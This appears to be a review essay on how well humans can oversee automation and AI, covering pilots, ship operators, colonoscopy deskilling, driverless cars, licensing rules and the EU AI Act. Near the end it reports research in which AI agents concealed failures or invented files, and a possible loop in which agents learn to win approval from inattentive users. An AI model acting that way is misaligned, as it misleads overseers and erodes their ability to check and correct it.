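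Crews also adjust to things other than faults. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had first entered into the flight computer. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), cite a similar finding that only 12 per cent of flights fully follow the prescribed path and heights on a common type of arrival. More than 40 per cent of the deviations from these procedures that crews reported were intentional. Many of these adjustments began with a controller's instruction or a change of runway, so counting them all as safety interventions would greatly exaggerate how often pilots prevent accidents.

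Sarter and colleagues also studied 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome, including the Qantas engine failure. They credit the crews' calmness, communication and persistence, and in some cases their military flying experience. But they chose these accidents because they ended well, so they cannot show whether crews without those qualities would have done worse. A comparison of five double engine failures with different outcomes is a better test, though a very small one. The human safeguard can also fail, and the report cites an Australian figure of about one pilot incapacitation per 34,000 flights.

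### Giving up a landing

The audits also provide a rare count of sacrifice decisions. In an unstabilised approach, the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing, and the crew should normally abandon the landing and climb away, which uses extra time and fuel. According to PARC/CAST, crews did this in only 3 per cent of unstabilised approaches. They landed within all the limits in 87 per cent, and in the other 10 per cent they landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway.

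Each uneventful landing gives the crew another reason to continue next time. The working group lists the absence of bad consequences as one reason pilots do not always follow procedures. The students in WaTrSim had a similar incentive, since breaking the rule brought an immediate benefit and only occasionally a penalty.

Climbing away is also difficult, as Casner's pilots found. In the audits, 98 per cent of the crews who climbed away exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A crew that continues may therefore be taking into account a real risk in climbing away. The audits do not show which choice is safer, because the accidents the rule is meant to prevent are too rare to measure in 9,155 flights.

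### Why successes leave no record

In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) investigated why aviation collects so little information about what people do well. Reporting systems collect accounts of events that reduced safety. Pilots and tower controllers told the researchers that adapting to routine disturbances was part of the job, so they saw no reason to report it.

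Human error plays a part in up to 80 per cent of aviation accidents, but this figure does not measure how many accidents people prevent. Some planners use it to argue for a smaller human role, although estimating what would happen without people requires both numbers.

Flight recordings can supply some of the missing information. Holbrook and colleagues used software to estimate, moment by moment, whether an aircraft was likely to be too fast when it reached 1,000 feet. They could then find flights in which the crew lowered the selected speed or slowed the descent in time. The recordings show what the crew did, but the researchers needed interviews to learn why. A pilot may have foreseen the problem, or a controller may have asked them to slow down.

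Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit by the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, which found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots fly by hand. Without that information, nobody can tell whether pilots practise enough.

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article that a NASA team wrote for the US pilots' union ALPA, credits pilots for the airlines' safety record. PARC/CAST credits pilots' skill too, but also better aircraft, training and procedures. The accident rate reflects how well people and equipment perform together, so it cannot show how much each contributes. The union also has a stake in the question, since it opposes plans to fly airliners with one pilot.

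### Ships that a computer holds in place

Some ships have to stay in one spot beside an offshore installation while people and cargo move between them. A dynamic positioning system keeps the ship still by using a computer that reads position, wind and motion sensors and controls the propellers and thrusters. An operator supervises the system and takes over when it fails or reaches its limits. Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues (2014), in *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making*, interviewed 13 operators with an average of 13 years' experience in this work and asked each to describe two critical incidents they had handled. Two operators could recall only one, so the study collected 24 incidents.

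Seven incidents began with outside forces such as the weather, six with problems in the power or positioning system, and six with human error. The other five began with faults in a position reference, component or piece of software. The table lists what the operators knew before each incident escalated.

| What the operator had done | Incidents out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Noticed that there was a problem | 19 |
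| Identified the cause | 10 |
| Expected a critical incident | 5 |

In nine incidents, the operator knew that something was wrong but not what had caused it. An operator can see that the ship has moved without knowing which part of the system has failed. In another five incidents, the operator did not realize there was a problem until the incident had begun.

In 18 of the 24 incidents, the operators then took manual control and followed the company's procedure. One said of such a case, "That is never questioned. The decision is to withdraw." Operators can follow the procedure without a diagnosis because stopping the job and moving away is safe whatever the cause. In effect, the company has made the sacrifice decision in advance. Bainbridge's rule about processes that can be stopped with little loss also applies here, although a person rather than a machine stops the job.

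In three of the other incidents, the operator found a more efficient solution within the procedures, and in three the operator deliberately broke them. All six were among the 19 incidents that the operator had not expected. The operators who broke procedures said they knew they had enough time, or enough power to stay in position. Their knowledge of the system let them do this safely, but an operator who had misjudged the available power could have given the same reasons just before a collision.

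Øvergård and colleagues asked only about incidents in which an accident could be avoided, so none of the 24 ended in one. The sample therefore cannot show how often operators fail to prevent accidents. The study also relied on the operators' memories of their own successes. It reconstructed the order of events but did not report reaction times, so the interviews cannot show how quickly the operators took over.

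The ship kept its position in only three incidents. In 20 it left its position because its own engines drove it off, it lacked the power to stay, or outside forces pushed it away. In the remaining one it was on a collision course. The operators avoided an accident every time, but they seldom did as well as the working automation.

### Doctors working without their AI

Hospital records can show how the same operators perform before and after automation arrives. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. They compared the three months before the software came into routine use with the three months after, counting only colonoscopies done without it.

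| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

If the earlier rate had continued, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the fall in the detection rate a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

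The study was not a randomised trial, so the software may not have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and detection may vary with the season or have been falling already. The researchers had only three months of data from each period, so they could not rule these explanations out.

Gan and Gan point out that even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have lost skill or may have made less effort. Three months is a short time to forget what an adenoma looks like, so less careful searching seems at least as likely. Doctors who are used to the software pointing out growths may look less thoroughly without it. The difference matters because a doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder, while one who has lost skill needs practice.

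The review found no other study with direct evidence of this loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial from 2026, also examined whether doctors learn from the software or lose skill. It followed doctors with different levels of experience over time instead of relying on old records. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure the national quality registry already used. The Norwegian researchers also noted that studies of everyday practice had begun to cast doubt on whether the software improves detection as much as the early randomised trials suggested. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of unaided skill could outweigh it.

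The effect may be different for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so differences between individuals could explain the result. But software that makes experts search less carefully could plausibly also teach beginners what to look for.

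### Cars with no operator on board

Driverless cars have no operator on board to take over. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). This is strong evidence that automation can be much safer than people on a common task.

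On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

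Most human drivers would have understood that the patrol cars meant they had to stop. The incident also shows a risk that crash rates do not measure. When one driver misreads a closure, the next may well read it correctly, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake.

### How the average can improve while rare cases get worse

The crash figures and the freeway ban are consistent with each other. In an example with invented numbers, 990,000 of a million car trips are ordinary and 10,000 involve something unusual, such as a closed road.

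| Invented example | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on 990,000 ordinary trips | 99 (1 in 10,000) | 9 (1 in 110,000) |
| Crashes on 10,000 unusual trips | 5 (1 in 2,000) | 10 (1 in 1,000) |
| All crashes | 104 | 19 |

The driverless cars crash 82 per cent less often overall, but they are twice as likely to crash on an unusual trip. Ordinary trips make up 99 per cent of the total, so the cars' weakness on unusual ones hardly affects the average.

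The average also depends on how common the unusual trips are. If their share rose from 1 to 10 per cent, perhaps because the company expanded to places with more roadworks, human drivers would have 90 + 50 = 140 crashes and driverless cars about 8 + 100 = 108. The driverless cars' advantage would shrink from 82 to 23 per cent, although neither the cars nor the drivers had changed. If the share rose above about 15 per cent, human drivers would be safer. A good record in one setting is therefore weaker evidence about a setting where unusual events are more frequent.

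In Gan and Gan's model, the organisation with the better checker catches more errors over the long run but fewer during outages. Similarly, a hospital could find more adenomas overall after introducing AI, even if its doctors found fewer than before when the software was unavailable.

Putting a driver in each car to handle the unusual trips could reduce crashes or increase them. If that driver did as well as the human drivers in the example, the total would fall from 19 crashes to 9 + 5 = 14. But the drivers in the example were already driving when the trouble began, while someone who had been sitting idle would need time to catch up. If this raised the crash rate on unusual trips to 1 in 500, the total would be 9 + 20 = 29, more than the 19 with no driver.

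In this example, adding a person helps only if they crash on fewer than 1 in 1,000 unusual trips after a long period with nothing to do. That can't be determined from human drivers' overall crash rate, which comes from people who were driving the whole time. It would require records of how people perform when they take over from automation on unusual trips, including the times they succeed.

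## Rules for human oversight of automated and AI systems

Regulators rarely have records of that kind. When they rely on a person as a safeguard, they usually require recent practice and regular tests, and assume that anyone who meets both requirements will cope. The nuclear and airline industries have had detailed rules like this for decades. The European Union now has a law requiring people to oversee AI, but it gives much less detail about how they should stay competent to do so.

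### What reactor operators and pilots must do

In the United States, licensed reactor operators must work regular shifts to remain eligible to work at the controls. According to eCFR's *Licenses*, part of the government's online code of federal regulations, they must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague before returning. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over between shifts.

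Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each retraining programme, which lasts at most two years. In the standard programme, they practise listed events at the plant or on a simulator. The events practised every year include start-up, shutdown, manual feedwater control, and losses of coolant and electrical power. Those practised every two years include the failure of a reactor instrument and of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction. The NRC may approve a different programme if the plant has designed it systematically around the demands of the job.

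The minimum number of shifts probably keeps operators familiar with their plant, but it cannot prepare them for rare events. Kluge found that running a simulated plant normally did not preserve the skill of starting it up. The list of events that operators must practise provides that preparation, though senior operators get credit for directing an exercise without touching the controls. The rules also do not guarantee a good decision. The Grand Gulf operators worked under them and still did not recognise that their reactor had met the condition for immediate shutdown.

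Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, an airline may use a pilot only if they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Those made in an approved simulator count. Pilots who miss the requirement must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing in the poorest visibility for which the airline has approval. The check pilot can ask for more.

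This rule does not say how much of a flight the pilot must fly by hand, so a pilot could meet it with a few minutes of hand flying every three months. Airlines have separate training and testing requirements.

### Advice about flying by hand

In January 2013 the FAA told airlines that it had found an increase in manual handling errors. Its alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), warned that continuous use of the autopilot and autothrottle does not reinforce manual skill and could leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload was low, and noted that long flights with extra crew may give some pilots little chance to practise. Airlines are not required to follow the recommendations in such alerts.

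A 2016 audit found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often pilots fly by hand. Gan and Gan report that the audit also found the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying without it.

The FAA then required airline training to include flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from stalls and flying an instrument arrival manually, according to its *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017). The Air France copilots had lacked training in hand flying with unreliable speed readings. On ordinary flights, the FAA still let the captain decide whether to fly by hand. It advised airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

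That advice is sensible, because a quota could push a tired crew to fly by hand in busy airspace. But setting a good quota requires knowing how much pilots practise and how well they fly as a result.

European rules are no stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) that some airlines required full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. The agency did not think the problem justified a binding directive, and it was more cautious than the FAA about extensive hand flying on passenger flights. It advised airlines to use flight recordings to monitor how precisely their pilots fly, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

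### What the EU requires of people who oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output, override or stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

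*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Industry has long given operators the same job, but the legal requirements for keeping them able to do it differ. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should maintain their competence when AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how to check that they could manage while part of the system was unavailable.

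| Requirement | US reactor operator | US airline pilot | Overseer of high-risk AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Amount not specified |
| Return after a gap | 40 supervised hours | Three supervised takeoffs and landings | Not specified |
| Regular test | Operating test every year | Separate training and checking rules | Not specified |
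| Practice with failures | Listed events every one or two years | Engine failure on return, others in training | Not specified |

One argument for the Act's general wording is that the same articles cover hiring software and medical devices, and no single number of hours could suit both. A strict regulator could also read "necessary competence" as a continuing duty, which an organisation would breach if its staff lost the skill. But an inspector at a nuclear plant can count shifts and read test results, while an inspector of an AI system has no comparable figures to check. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that regulators will find it difficult to turn the Act's requirements into tests.

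An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

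### Whether people can do what the rules assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that such policies rely on officials to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He thought the policies could then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable because someone is supposed to be checking it. Gaube and colleagues cite him when they warn of an illusion of control.

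The Berlin experiments support Green's argument, since most students misled by a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. The evidence from ship operators counts against it, but comes only from incidents that ended without an accident. Those operators could usually see that the ship was in trouble, and they had a safe response that did not require a diagnosis. Green's argument is therefore strongest where the overseer has to judge a stream of plausible answers, as in many organisations that use AI, and weaker where a failure is obvious and stopping is safe.

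Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the people who built it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The dispute over the Ethiopian Airlines crash shows how this can happen. A manufacturer that can point to what the crew should have done has less reason to fix its software.

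Sellen and Horvitz (2023), two Microsoft researchers, cite Elish's concern in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* but still want a clear hierarchy with a person in charge. They concede that a machine may be more accurate at some predictions and that human control does not always improve the outcome, but they see an advantage in making one person explicitly accountable for weighing the information and the consequences. Holding that person accountable is fair only if they have the information, time and power to act. Article 26 helps by requiring that overseers have authority, but an overseer with formal authority to stop a system may still lose a bonus for doing so.

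### Designing oversight that works

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism but argue that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The group includes Linda Onnasch, who led the meta-analysis of the lumberjack effect.

Human oversight can be divided into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and a helpful action must be available. Separating these requirements makes it possible to identify why oversight failed. The student who opened the right reading without taking it in failed to interpret it, so more information would not have helped. The second mate on the cruise ship lacked information because he did not know what settings his superiors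 had chosen.

They also spread oversight among several people. If an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, a radiologist corrects its mistakes in individual reports. A safety officer watches the results of many scans for signs that the tool is getting worse, and can ask its developers to retrain it. A compliance officer checks that the hospital meets its legal duties. This answers part of Elish's objection, because the radiologist is no longer the only person responsible for a tool that keeps making the same mistake.

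Gaube and colleagues turned these ideas into a form that organisations can fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the form showed that two people shared the oversight role and that each could leave a problem to the other. Finding this is useful, but they did not measure whether filling in the form reduced harm. They also do not say what regulators should do when effective oversight is impossible.

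The problem may get worse with use for AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent repeatedly asks its user to approve actions, the user stops reading the requests carefully. They cite interviews in which experienced programmers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who work this way get less practice at the judgement they need to catch a serious error.

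Mitchell and colleagues also describe how users' inattention could affect later versions of an AI. Developers often train AI on people's reactions to its output. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed plans, and developers count each approval as a success, those versions may learn to produce more such plans. The researchers present this loop as a possibility and do not report observing it.

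In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while its plan is still running. They agree that better explanations would help, but doubt that these would solve the problem, because people often do not read an explanation closely and may simply be reassured by it.

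Their case is stronger on inattention than on lasting loss of skill. Much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts or from people who were using a tool at the time. The colonoscopy study comes closer to showing lasting loss, but it could not distinguish lost skill from less careful searching.

### Where the comparison with pilots breaks down

An autopilot hands over one aircraft, but an AI agent can present hundreds of decisions. If it asks for approval 600 times in an eight-hour day, a person who does nothing else has 48 seconds for each request. If a proper check takes three minutes, they can check only 160 requests, about a quarter. A more skilled person would check faster, but still could not realistically check all 600 properly. The organisation has to limit what the agent may do without approval, use software to check routine points, group related actions for a single review,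 or slow the agent down.

Speed causes a separate problem. Passi and Singh (2026), drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through later work. Unlike a pilot, who can still fly the aircraft after taking over, a person who takes over from an agent that has deleted files can only try to restore them. In the National Research Council's terms, the time available may run out before the overseer sees anything.

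A pilot who doubts one altimeter can read another, but someone overseeing an AI agent may have only the agent's own account of what it did. That account may be unreliable, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures or invented files. Independent logs of the agent's actions would help if someone has time to read them.

Pilots also learn to fly by hand before they rely on an autopilot, so practice can restore something they once knew. But a new employee may use AI from the first day. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, worry about trainee surgeons who become good at verifying an answer without learning to produce one. Unlike an experienced surgeon, a trainee may have no past cases to compare with the machine's plan. For some tasks, such as screening millions of payments for fraud, no one could do the whole job by hand,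 so there is no manual performance to return to.

Pilots have a personal reason to be careful because they are on board. The person overseeing an AI system is often also the person who wants its output, and may suffer little if someone else is harmed. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want organisations to give these two roles to different people where they can.

Some of the differences make oversight easier. Radiologists and employers have far more time than a pilot in a stall. A radiologist who doubts an AI diagnosis can often look again or ask a colleague, and an employer can nearly always delay a hiring decision.

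Nuclear regulation offers another model for emergencies in which nobody could act in time. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a new US rule creates a class of reactors whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to control the events they must withstand. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the NRC decides whether a plant qualifies when it approves the plant's licence. Operators at these plants do not need individual licences, but eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still sets requirements for their training. Bainbridge had earlier argued for automatic protection wherever a failure develops too fast for a person to respond.

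AI regulators could similarly require makers to show either that an overseer can prevent the harm in time or that the system is acceptably safe if the overseer does nothing. Many AI systems could not yet meet the second condition, because their makers cannot list what might go wrong as fully as a reactor designer can. If the maker can show neither, the remaining options are to restrict what the system may do or not to use it for that task.

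### A checklist that an organisation could test

The evidence on operators suggests eight conditions that an organisation could test before it counts on a person as a safeguard.

| Condition | How to test it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Switch off the AI and give overseers new cases, some with planted errors | They miss many errors or reject much sound work |
| Visible failure | Feed the system bad data in a drill, without an alarm | Nobody notices before harm would occur |
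| Time to act | Time everyone from the start of the failure to an effective response | The slowest people take longer than the time available |
| Authority to stop | Run a drill in which stopping costs output | Overseers wait for permission or expect a penalty |
| Safe fallback | Stop the system and continue without it | Stopping creates a new danger |
| Manageable workload | Multiply the number of decisions by the time a proper check takes | The total exceeds the hours in the shift |
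| Independent information | Ask overseers to confirm a result without using the AI's own account | They have no other source |
| Shared responsibility | Review past incidents | Every inquiry ends with the overseer's mistake |

Regulators in some established industries already test operators' unaided skill and time to act each year. For AI, Vaishya and Vaish propose regular "AI-off" assessments and cases in which the AI's recommendation conflicts with an expert's. During training, they want surgeons to form their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer, then explain any difference. They cite aviation as a model, although much of its advice on manual flying is still voluntary. Their proposal appeared in an editorial, and they have not tested it.

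Unaided skill needs careful scoring, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. Gan and Gan recommend a standard measure, d′ ("d-prime"), which counts false alarms as well:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.64. A reviewer who catches 50 of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejects 5 of 100 sound cases scores 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. A reviewer who catches 80 errors but wrongly rejects 40 sound cases scores 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09. The second reviewer catches more errors but is worse at telling sound cases from errors.

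A test of this size has a standard error of about 0.25 for the first reviewer, so their true score could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.1. That is precise enough to distinguish them from someone who catches 90 per cent of errors with the same false alarm rate, who would score 2.93, but not to detect a small loss of skill between tests. Detecting that would require more cases, longer intervals between tests or results pooled across staff. Testing the AI on the same cases would also show whether it had become less accurate without anyone noticing.

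Planted errors test staff only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Staff who expect a drill will be more alert than usual, so the organisation should mix planted errors into ordinary work and vary them. The Dutch pilots who practised without knowing what would fail coped better with a new combination of faults. Drills may also help staff resist wrong advice, since the Berlin students who had seen their aid fail once were less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that recording how overseers perform is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to set pay, staff may learn to find planted errors and neglect other errors.

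A drill that tests an overseer's authority needs to involve a real sacrifice, or it will show only that staff know the rule. In the WaTrSim simulation, people paid only for output broke the safety rule far more often than those who earned half their pay for safety. An organisation could have an overseer stop a live service for an hour and see whether anyone objects. It also needs to decide beforehand what happens after a stop. A ship can move away from an installation, but a patient whose insulin pump stops needs another source of insulin.

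Gan and Gan want a reserve above the minimum because a good score in a drill does not show that skill will last through a long outage. They also suggest a trial to measure how quickly skill declines. An organisation would introduce an AI checker to its teams in random order, test each team without it before and after, and give some teams extra training. If unaided scores fell after the checker was introduced, except in the teams with extra training, the organisation would know that the loss was real and that training could prevent it.
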